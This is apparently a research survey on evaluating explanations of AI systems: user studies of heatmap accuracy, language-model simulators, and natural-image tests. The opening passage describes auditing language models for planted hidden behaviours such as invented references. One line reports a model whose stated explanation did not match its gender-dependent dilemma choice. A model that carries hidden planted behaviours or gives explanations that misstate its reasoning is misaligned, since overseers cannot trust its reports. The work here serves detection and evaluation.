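Kane and colleagues propose a method that removes part of the need to know what to look for. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. They measure this by

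$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}.$$

A high $R$ at a small $p$ suggests that the behaviour was already there. With suitable values of $p$, the method separated all five of the paper's own altered models from unaltered controls, which ten kinds of prompt had failed to do. It also separated the ordinary model from the seven AuditBench models that had passed the paper's check, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. The examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For the model that invents references, they showed an assistant naming the wrong authors.

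An auditor can therefore use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but still has to suspect something close to the trigger. Like the question about colour, the method tests an idea that someone has already had.

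## Varying how accurate the explanation is

People may learn little from an explanation because it is wrong about the network, or because it is right but hard to use. The concepts for Peeky and Stretchy could have failed for either reason, because Sixt and colleagues had to use the ones the algorithm produced. Baer and colleagues made the explanations themselves and chose how accurate they would be. Their study tested whether more accurate explanations help people understand the system better, as researchers who score explanations automatically often assume.

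Here, an explanation is accurate if it matches what the system actually used. Baer and colleagues call this correctness, and other researchers call it faithfulness or fidelity.

### A peak hidden in a random walk

Participants saw curves of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers started each curve with a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at each point. They then added a 30-point peak for Class A or a 30-point valley for Class B at a random place.

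The added peak or valley is hard to find without help because a random walk has peaks and valleys of its own. With a step size of 0.15, the walk typically drifts by about 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 points, which is close to the added peak or valley's height of 1.

A heatmap over the curve highlighted a band of about 30 points. In the most accurate version, the band covered exactly the added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers slid it left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. At 55%, the band was 13.5 points out of place. They also added some noise to the heatmap and smoothed the result to make it look like a real attribution. They did this in the same way at every accuracy level, so only the position of the band differed.

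Peaks and valleys get the same colours and are equally likely anywhere along the curve, so the heatmap could stay on screen during the test without revealing the class.

The researchers' "AI" was the rule they had used to generate the curves, not a trained network, so they knew exactly what it relied on. With a trained network, they would have had to estimate each heatmap's accuracy using a measure that might be unreliable. The network might also have learned something other than the peaks and valleys. In *xaitimesynth*, the paper on the software that generated the curves, Baer (2026) warns that a network may pick up accidental differences between the classes. However, the heatmaps didn't come from a real attribution method. The study measures how people respond to one kind of error, and real methods may make others.

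### What happened to people's predictions

Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one accuracy level, with about 50 people per level. They first predicted the AI's answers for 20 training curves. They saw the AI's answer after each prediction and had to work out the rule from this feedback. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 test curves without feedback. Half the curves in each phase belonged to each class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

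On the test curves, average accuracy was 69.0% with full overlap, 62.5% with 85%, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%.

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues ran a one-sided test for a fall in accuracy and a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points.

| Overlap compared | Change in points (95% interval) | Fall detected? | Fall of 10 points ruled out? | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
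| 85% with 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% with 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.2) | No | Yes | No meaningful difference |

"Meaningful reduction" is a slightly generous label, because it only means that accuracy fell and that the fall could be 10 points or more. The true loss at 70% overlap could be as small as 7 points. There was clearly a loss, though. The researchers didn't correct for making five comparisons, but all three falls they detected would remain statistically significant after a strict correction.

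The inconclusive comparison probably matters most in practice, because Baer and colleagues think real attribution methods could plausibly differ by this much. If the true difference is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the same one-sided test.

Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference, but the evidence for it is weak. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, which fits a steady decline just as well. It then levelled off at 70% overlap, but by that point the group was only 4.4 points above chance, so a further fall of 10 points was hardly possible unless the heatmaps had pushed people well below chance. This looks like a floor effect, and on an easier task the 70% heatmaps might be better than the 55% ones.

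People still did surprisingly badly at 70%. Even at 55%, the middle of the peak or valley was inside the highlighted band, so someone who knew the rule could have made some use of the heatmap. The misplaced bands may have hurt performance mainly during training, by making the rule harder to discover. With full overlap, the group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh training curve. The other groups' averages were never reliably above chance during training, although the 85% group's was above chance in the test. Telling half of the participants the rule at the start would show how much of the drop in performance comes from failing to learn it.

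Every group had a heatmap, so the study also can't show whether a 70% heatmap is better than none. The 70% heatmap may have given people no useful information, or it may have drawn their attention away from the peak. Adding a group that saw only the curves would help settle this.

### Two groups behind one average

With full overlap, the scores have two peaks, because some people predicted nearly everything correctly and others did little better than guess. The average of 69% therefore describes the participants poorly. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. A person who guesses has a 0.6% chance of doing that, so these people had almost certainly learned something.

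If the other 28 were all guessing, the 23 must have averaged about 92% for the whole group to average 69%. A mixture like this would have a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the actual figure was 23.7.

With 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. The standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, not much more than the 11.2 that guessing produces on 20 questions. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

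A comparison of averages can miss differences between people. One explanation might bring everyone to 69%, while another brings half of the people to 90% and leaves the rest guessing. The second would be far more useful to a company that can choose or train its auditors. A researcher who expects such a split could preregister a second measure, such as the share of people who score at least 80%.

The rule was simple, and it isn't clear why more than half of the group failed to reach 80% with perfectly accurate heatmaps. Some people may not have tried hard, which is difficult to check online. Others seem to have misunderstood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighting, for example that it "focused on the hot areas", and not the shape of the curve. Better instructions might have helped them more than more accurate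 heatmaps.

### Predicting without naming the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. An answer counted as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys.

| Overlap | Correct rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully accurate heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 named none. Guessing would be very unlikely to get even 2 of the people shown these heatmaps to 80%, so the 11 who didn't name the right rule had learned to predict the AI but couldn't correctly say how it worked.

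The participants may have learned to connect the shapes under the highlighting with the two classes without putting the connection into words. Or they may have known more than their answers showed. Psychologists designed a weather prediction task to study learning without awareness, and people with amnesia did about as well at it as healthy people. But *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* (Kemény, 2014) says later studies found that healthy adults could report some of what they had learned. A single written answer about an abstract curve could easily miss such knowledge. Baer and colleagues suggest interviews, or asking people to think aloud as they predict.

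People who named the rule didn't always predict well either. With full overlap, 12 of the 14 who named it scored at least 80%, compared with 8 of 17 at 85% overlap. A slightly misplaced heatmap may make even a known rule harder to apply. However, the groups are small, and someone who wrote little more than "peaks" could get credit for naming the rule without understanding it.

Whether prediction counts as understanding depends on what the person needs to do. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) treats predicting and explaining as separate abilities. People can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes what, but to explain it they must be able to put their knowledge into words. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) similarly distinguishes knowing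 how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Prediction may be enough for someone who only has to anticipate a system's mistakes. But an auditor has to report what the system relies on, and 9 of the 23 best predictors would have reported the wrong thing.

These results also complicate Mayne and colleagues' proposal to call an explanation faithful if people who see it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The heatmaps with full overlap were accurate by construction, but they helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all. A low score on a prediction test therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the score also depends on the reader.

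### Feeling that one understands

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. This table compares the share who agreed that they understood it with the share who could demonstrate that understanding.

| Share of participants | 100% overlap | 70% overlap | 55% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they understood the AI | 59% | 40% | 37% |
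| Scored at least 80% on the test | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Named the right rule | 27% | 8% | 4% |

None of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps could predict the AI well, but more than a third of them felt that they understood it. They had reason to doubt this, because feedback during training had shown that about half of their predictions were wrong.

With full overlap, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements. At the other levels, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with full overlap, how strongly people claimed to understand the AI was almost unrelated to how well they could predict it among the half who scored below 80%. The correlations within each half are rough, because the halves had only 23 and 28 people.

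People overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to write step-by-step explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites a similar finding for AI, in which people who had seen explanations of single outputs rated their understanding lower after a test of their knowledge.

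People may also answer an easier question than the one on the form. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A participant who agreed that they understood the AI may have meant only that they knew how to use the curves and the heatmap.

Researchers still use such ratings as their main results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model's explanation accompanied a visualisation. The ratings alone can't establish that people understood more, though they may have. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on heatmaps, warns against inferring usefulness from ratings of trust or usability.

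### Other errors, and an AI that makes mistakes

Besides sliding the band sideways, we can make a heatmap less accurate by making the band too wide, so that it covers more than the peak, or too narrow, so that it cuts off part of the peak. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether heatmaps matched objects in photographs. People more readily accepted heatmaps that covered too much than ones that covered too little. The study tested how people judge a heatmap, not what they learn from it, but it suggests that two heatmaps with the same accuracy score could affect people differently.

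The errors were also unusually regular, because every heatmap in a group was out of place by the same amount. A real method with an average overlap of 85% might be almost perfect on most inputs and badly wrong on a few. People might learn the rule from the good heatmaps and then be misled by the bad ones. A study could test this by keeping the average overlap the same and varying how the errors are spread across heatmaps.

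The simulated AI also never made a mistake. An accurate heatmap therefore showed both how the AI classified an image and what distinguished the two classes, and participants who learned to tell the classes apart had also learned how the AI did it. When a network has a planted bias, the features it uses can differ from those that define the class. For a Peeky with ambiguous legs, an accurate explanation has to point to the colour, although colour isn't what makes the animal a Peeky. People may find such an explanation harder to believe than one that fits what they know about the task.

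Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to find out whether people notice flawed reasoning when the explanation shows it correctly. They also suggest extending the method to counterfactual and concept-based explanations, which would need their own definitions of accuracy. For example, a researcher could render accurate rows of counterfactual images of the block animals, in which colour changes as much as the network's reliance on it warrants, and inaccurate rows, in which colour changes too little or the background changes instead.

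## Replacing human participants with language models

Each new variation on Baer and colleagues' experiment would need another group of about 50 people. A simulator, which is a language model or other program that makes predictions in place of a participant, is far cheaper. Sixt and colleagues' human studies cost about £5,000, while Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, collected more than 450,000 predictions from a language model for about $7.

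Also unlike a person, a language model used as a simulator keeps no memory between prompts, so it can answer the same question with and without the explanation, and its first answer won't affect its second. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same model.

How closely a simulator must resemble people depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the researcher only wants to choose which explanations to test on people, the simulator's results need to rank the explanations in the same order as people's results would. If the researcher wants to claim that an explanation raises people's accuracy by 10 points, it must raise the simulator's accuracy by about as much as it raises people's. In both cases, the gain has to come from what the explanation conveys about the network, not from something the simulator already knew. Running one simulator 1,000 times gives a more precise estimate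 for that simulator, but no information about how people differ from it or from each other.

### Early simulators

SimEvals, a method from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trains a program on the information a person would see, including the explanation, and tests whether it can answer the question the person would face. The training uses no human answers. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that SimEvals' results showed some alignment with human decisions. If the program succeeds, the explanation contains useful information, but people may still fail to find it. The classifier that recognised biased networks from their heatmaps had the same limitation.

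*ALMANACS* (2023) used a general language model as the simulator and language models as the systems to explain. On average, none of the explanation methods beat the no-explanation control. The explanations may have been poor, or the simulator may have been unable to use good ones. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs to give the simulator an explanation known to be good.

### How ConSim works

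ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers, such as a network that guesses someone's occupation from a short biography. Each concept appears as a list of the words that activate it most, for example "surgery; operation; scalpel". The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and the names of the classes. In some versions it also sees which concepts matter most for each class.
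2. It reads 20 texts with the network's outputs. In some versions it also sees which concepts contributed to each output.
3. It predicts the network's outputs for 20 new texts, without any explanations.

The network misclassified half of the 40 texts. The score is the share of predictions that match the network's output. The baseline uses the same prompt without the concepts.

Poché and colleagues compared five ways of extracting concepts, plus a simple version that treats each neuron as a concept. Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so they counted how often each method beat each of the others under identical conditions. The best method, non-negative matrix factorisation, beat the baseline in 65% of comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. Two other methods ranked below no explanation. The same method ranked first with GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. The result fits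 Zhang and colleagues' finding that people interpret concepts more easily when the method excludes negative numbers, although the participants in that study did a different task.

However, almost all the benefit came from prompts that hid the names of the classes. With the real names and 20 examples, adding concepts from the three best methods lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.5 points. When labels such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "surgeon", the same concepts raised the score by 4 to 6 points, and by 15 points if the simulator saw no examples. Poché and colleagues suggest that with real names the simulator took a shortcut by classifying the biographies itself. They also acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods in the same order.

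### A score of 0.7 without any explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) replicated the earlier study with six datasets and four newer simulators, and added attributions and written rationales. Two of the researchers had worked on both studies. The concept methods ranked roughly as before. With the real class names, concepts generally raised the scores of three simulators by only one to three points. Attributions reliably helped one of these three, and rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

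The researchers also tested the simulators with only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the network's outputs. The simulators had no information about this particular network, but they still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Let $m_c$ be the share of the network's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and $m_e$ the share of its errors. Half of the test items are errors, so

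$$\text{score} = \frac{m_c + m_e}{2}.$$

A simulator that always gives the true label matches every correct output and no errors, so it scores 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 has $m_e = 1.4 - m_c$. Since $m_c$ can't exceed 1, it must match at least 40% of the errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match 50% of the errors.

The likely reason is that the same texts mislead both the simulator and the network. A surgeon's biography that mostly describes hospital work might look like a physician's to any reader. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the dataset's labels. A simulator can therefore score well by making the mistakes anyone would make, even when the test includes many of the network's errors.

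On film reviews, the simulators had a different problem, which was that they classified the reviews instead of predicting the network's output. Their answers nearly always matched the review's true sentiment, so they agreed with the network only 45% to 53% of the time. When the researchers explicitly told one simulator to reproduce the network's output, even where the simulator would disagree with it, its scores generally fell.

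The content of the concepts also made little difference. Two methods both scored 0.712 for a network that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist".

The explanations may have given the simulators little new information, so Poché and colleagues don't conclude that the simulators ignored them. The clearest gains came from texts whose emotions were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more to learn. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger model might be better at predicting a network whose answers differ from its own, but it would also be better at solving the task without help.

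### Why hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem

When occupations have labels such as "Class_0", the simulator can't choose the label for an occupation from the biography alone, but it can if the explanation reveals what the labels stand for. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation whose only concept for each class was the class's name. It associates Class_0 with "surgeon" and contains no other information about how the network works.

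This empty explanation scored 13.8 points above the baseline and 2.2 points above the best real method. When the prompt already contained the class names, its advantage over the baseline was only 0.2 points, so nearly all of that advantage had come from decoding the labels.

The best real method therefore beat the baseline by about 11.6 points, but nobody can tell from the score how much of that gain reflects knowledge of the network. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms and descriptions, such as "dentistry" and "teeth", would still give away the label. Unlike the label leakage in human studies, this leak comes from the learning phase, since the test items have no explanations.

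Invented classes would avoid much of this. A simulator can't work out how to classify an animal from the names "Peeky" and "Stretchy", so there is no need to hide them. A planted colour bias also causes the network to make errors that a reader who relies on the legs wouldn't make. But a language model's training data may include the 2022 study, and with it the fact that blue animals were more often Peekies. A researcher would have to draw a new bias at random, and preferably invent new animals as well.

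### Agreement with people

In the study where explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points, Hong and Roth also had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1 predict the model's answers to altered questions. Explanations appeared to help these two language models far more than they helped people, but the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no.

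Explanations led the simulators to attempt many more questions. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 67% without explanations and 95% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 89% to 86%.

For a fairer comparison, the table scores the simulators as if they had flipped a coin whenever they declined to make a prediction. It uses the published results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of altered question. The figures for people also include explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering, and they cover fewer questions.

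| Who predicted | Gain with declined questions marked wrong | Accuracy without explanations, coin flips for declined | Gain, coin flips for declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 points | 68% | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 points | 72% | 7 points |
| People | Could not decline | 61% | 2 points |

Even after this adjustment, the simulators gained several times as much as people did. People also started with the lowest accuracy, so they had the most room to improve.

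The individual answers didn't match well either. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them, when two coin flips would agree half the time. GPT-4.1, the more capable simulator, was no closer to people, agreeing on about 57% in both cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59% average with explanations covers a wide range, from 82% on questions with added background facts to 30% on questions that changed an underlying assumption. Hase and colleagues had earlier compared a language model with three researchers and also found only modest agreement on individual items.

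These studies don't rule out that a simulator could rank explanations as people do, because two groups can make different mistakes and still benefit most from the same method. Testing this directly requires showing the same explanations to people and the simulator. Agreement between simulators is not a substitute for that test. In the ConSim replication, three simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time, probably in part because they shared the same knowledge of the task.

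### Evidence that explanations help simulators

Mayne and colleagues used stronger models than the ConSim replication and found larger, more consistent benefits from explanations. They had 18 language models answer questions and explain their answers. For example, a model was given a description of a patient and had to answer whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. A second language model then predicted the first model's answer for another patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

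The other patient came from the same real dataset and differed in only one or two features, such as age. The altered questions were therefore realistic and close enough to the original for the explanation to be relevant. The researchers used five language models as simulators and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the simulators' predictions. Average accuracy was 64% to 75% without explanations and 70% to 82% with them, depending on which model gave the explanations. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. These figures were similar when the researchers reworded the prompts.

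Explanations helped less in some cases than the average suggests. They removed 43% of errors on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions considerably worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Cases like this, where all five simulators were wrong even with the explanation, made up between 6% and 15% of the total for each of the ten models with published figures.

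Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model could, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the simulators' errors, and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. A model's own explanations did better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process that other models lack. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the simulators learned could have come from another competent model.

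Part of the gain also came from correcting the simulators' habit of predicting that the answer would change when it didn't. Without explanations, they made this error in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they made it in 12% to 20%. People may not have the same habit. In Hong and Roth's study, many participants assumed that the answer would stay the same if the altered question was close to the original. If people make fewer of these errors to begin with, an explanation that mainly corrects them will help people less.

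A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even a good explanation can't prevent every prediction error. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a simulator could do if it always predicted the model's most likely answer. For one Qwen model, this simulator would remove 78% of errors, while explanations removed 36%. For a Gemma model, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore limits the score, but most of the errors that remain after explanations are given have another cause.

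### Stronger simulators can reverse the result

The five simulators in this study differed in how much they gained:

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

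Explanations raised the scores of the two best simulators by about 5 points and those of the others by 11 to 12. The best simulators had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully account for their smaller gains, because explanations also removed a smaller share of their errors. In this study, the choice of simulator affected the size of the gain more than the ranking of models by how helpful their explanations were. Those rankings were fairly similar across simulators (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

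*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case where replacing human participants with language models changed the conclusion. The researchers used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in language models and edit the prompts to discover the cause. One model, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It seemed to have relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

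The researchers then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigator's explanations as examples. They tested the trained models' explanations by asking simulators whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

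Suppose, for example, that an explanation points to the right answer 70% of the time and simulators always follow it. A simulator that would otherwise be right 60% of the time improves by 10 points, and one that would otherwise be right 80% of the time gets 10 points worse. A researcher who tested only one of them would call the explanation helpful or harmful depending on which one they tested.

This is a problem for a benchmark meant to last for years. If researchers replace the simulator with each new generation of models, scores may fall even though the explanations are no worse. If they keep the old one, the benchmark may give high scores to explanations that would mislead a more capable reader. They also can't just choose a simulator that is about as accurate as people, because Hong and Roth's participants had the lowest accuracy and also gained the least.

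### Modelling how people reason

General language models can consult every example in the prompt when they answer, while a person may forget some or stop paying attention. CoAX tries to build these human limits into the simulator. Rawshan and colleagues first had 20 students think aloud as they predicted the outputs of classifiers for wines, incomes and types of forest. Each input had five attributes. Some students saw how important each attribute was, and some also saw which class it supported.

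The researchers turned the students' methods into four strategies:

- Pick a few attributes that seem to matter in general, and ignore the explanation.
- Look at the attributes that the explanation marks as important for this input, and recall similar cases.
- Add up the evidence for each class.
- Look for patterns in the importance scores and ignore the attributes' actual values, which is usually a mistake.

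For the strategies that depend on remembered cases, the program gives each earlier example a weight of

$$S = e^{-\alpha d}\, t^{-\lambda},$$

where $d$ is how different the example is from the new input, $t$ is the time since the person saw it, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences count. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so an example seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The program forgets examples that are too old. In the simplest strategy, the probability of predicting a class is that class's share of the total weight.

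Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 other people and found the strategy and settings that best fitted each session. When people saw importance scores, the strategy that ignores them was the best match in 22% to 35% of sessions. About 14% of participants were best described as guessing. Unlike a single accuracy score, this kind of detail can show why an explanation fails.

CoAX's fit is less impressive once its extra settings are taken into account. When people saw which class each attribute supported, CoAX typically gave a probability of 73% to the answer they chose, compared with 65% for the best of three standard machine learning programs. But CoAX had more settings to adjust, with only 18 answers to fit in each session. On a measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, CoAX scored 25.7 and the best standard program 21.3. On the same measure, CoAX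 led slightly when people saw only importance scores (25.8 against 27.0) or no explanation (26.0 against 26.7). The researchers didn't compare CoAX with a language model.

The accuracy of simulated groups of participants closely matched that of the real groups, with a correlation of 0.988. However, the researchers had given the simulated groups the same mix of strategies as the real participants, with settings fitted to the real participants' answers. A better test would be to predict how well new people will do with a new kind of explanation.

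Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoAX to form hypotheses, for example about how accuracy changes with the number of training examples, and say that conclusive claims still need real user studies. To use it for Peeky and Stretchy, a researcher would first have to find out how people reason about the pictures, and could start with the written answers from 2022. Many participants expected a rule without exceptions, so a simulator that never expects one would probably overestimate how many people find the colour bias.

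### A checklist for using a simulator

- Use a task that the simulator can't solve from general knowledge, such as new invented animals with a randomly chosen bias. Test it with only the task description and class names to see how much it can predict without information about the network.
- Report accuracy separately for the network's correct outputs and its errors. Include errors that the planted bias causes, since a simulator can match ordinary errors without knowing anything about the network.
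- Make the simulator answer every question, as people must.
- Include a handwritten explanation that states the planted bias correctly. If even this doesn't help, a poor result for the other explanations may be the simulator's fault.
- Include an explanation that only names the class, and explanations taken from another model or input. A real explanation should beat them.
- Use several simulators of different strengths and report each one's results. If they disagree about whether an explanation helps, an average will hide it.
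- Report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance. With thousands of runs, even a tiny gain can be significant.
- Check that the simulator reproduces a known human result, such as concepts doing worse than the logit-sorted grid. Then test at least two of the new explanations on people, including one that the simulator ranked low, and compare the gains as well as the order.

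## Whether results carry over to natural data and real use

Suppose people find the colour bias in Peeky and Stretchy more often with a new kind of explanation than with the grid. To recommend the new explanation to someone who audits a chest-scan classifier, we have to assume that its advantage holds for other biases, for photographs, for people who know the subject and for biases that nobody planted. If the explanation is meant to support decisions, we also have to assume that people who understand the network better make better decisions. Researchers have tested most of these assumptions separately, and each can fail.

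### Failure and success on simple data

Sixt and colleagues claim only that explanations that fail on the block animals will also fail on natural images, because natural images have overlapping features too, along with other difficulties.

Success carries over less readily to natural data, which has difficulties that the simple data leave out. The 2022 study asked about five factors, while a photograph has an unknown number of factors that could matter. Counterfactual images are also harder to make for photographs. A faint change in a plain background misled 12 people in the study, and a street scene has many more places for such changes.

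Failure on a synthetic task suggests failure on natural data only if the synthetic task is easier in every way that matters. It is harder in one way, because people have no names for the parts of an invented animal. Half a block animal means little to them when highlighted, whereas they recognise a patch of snow at once. The concepts in the study were also only weakly related to the logit, and another network might have produced better ones. The argument from failure is most convincing for limitations built into a method, such as a heatmap's inability to separate colour from shape.

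### Three tasks with natural images

Colin and colleagues ran the same prediction experiment on three sets of natural images. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by outline. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the network often confused the two.

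The table shows the Utility of six attribution methods and of the uninformative control heatmap. A score of 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
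| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than the baseline for huskies, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

Grad-CAM helped more with huskies than with leaves, but the ratios overstate the difference because people without heatmaps already got 75% of the leaves right, compared with 62% of the huskies. With Grad-CAM, people made 54% fewer errors on huskies and 30% fewer on leaves, which is still a large difference. The six methods' rankings on the two tasks were almost unrelated (rank correlation about −0.1). However, five of the six scores for leaves lie between 1.10 and 1.13, and with about 30 people per group, their order could easily be due to chance.

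Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which regions of an image influence the network but not which features of those regions matter. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help if both kinds of fox have ears and the network responds to their shape. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each dataset. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped. With only three datasets, any other difference between the fox dataset and the other two could produce the same pattern. Still, the result supports Sixt and colleagues' argument, because the heatmaps failed on photographs where the difference between the classes probably lies within the highlighted region.

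The researchers also checked whether Deletion, an automatic measure of faithfulness, could have predicted which methods would help. Deletion removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and records how far the network's score drops. It had at best a weak relation to Utility, and possibly a negative one. People did learn more from accurate heatmaps when Baer and colleagues controlled the accuracy directly, so accuracy can still matter. Deletion may measure it badly, since the score depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

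Researchers would have recommended Grad-CAM if they had tested only on the huskies, and rejected all six methods if they had tested only on the foxes. Two4Two has the same weakness if researchers use a single dataset. They could generate several, for example one with a bias in the background, one with a bias in the animal's colour and one in which two factors interact. At Sixt and colleagues' estimate of £1,400 per comparison, testing a method on all three would cost about £4,200.

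Ratings by language models can't replace tests with people. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports that language models rated explanations about equally highly on synthetic and real-world datasets, with average interpretability scores of 4.83 and 4.69. But these ratings are opinions about the explanations, and don't show that people would learn equally well from them in both settings.

### What an attribution can't settle

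Some attribution methods have a mathematical limitation that applies to both synthetic and natural data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" and "linear". In a complete method, the feature scores add up to the difference between the network's output for an input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. In a linear method, if the output is a sum of separate effects from each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are both.

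In this invented example, three networks compute a logit from an animal's redness, with everything else fixed. The logit follows a straight line between the values in the table. The animal we want to explain has a redness of 4, and the baseline is a blue animal with a redness of 0. Because only redness varies, completeness requires the attribution for redness to equal the logit at 4 minus the logit at 0.

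| Redness | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 (this animal) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Attribution | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but making the animal redder raises A's logit and lowers B's. C behaves exactly like A from 3 upwards, but its attribution is 0, so a user could easily conclude that redness doesn't matter.

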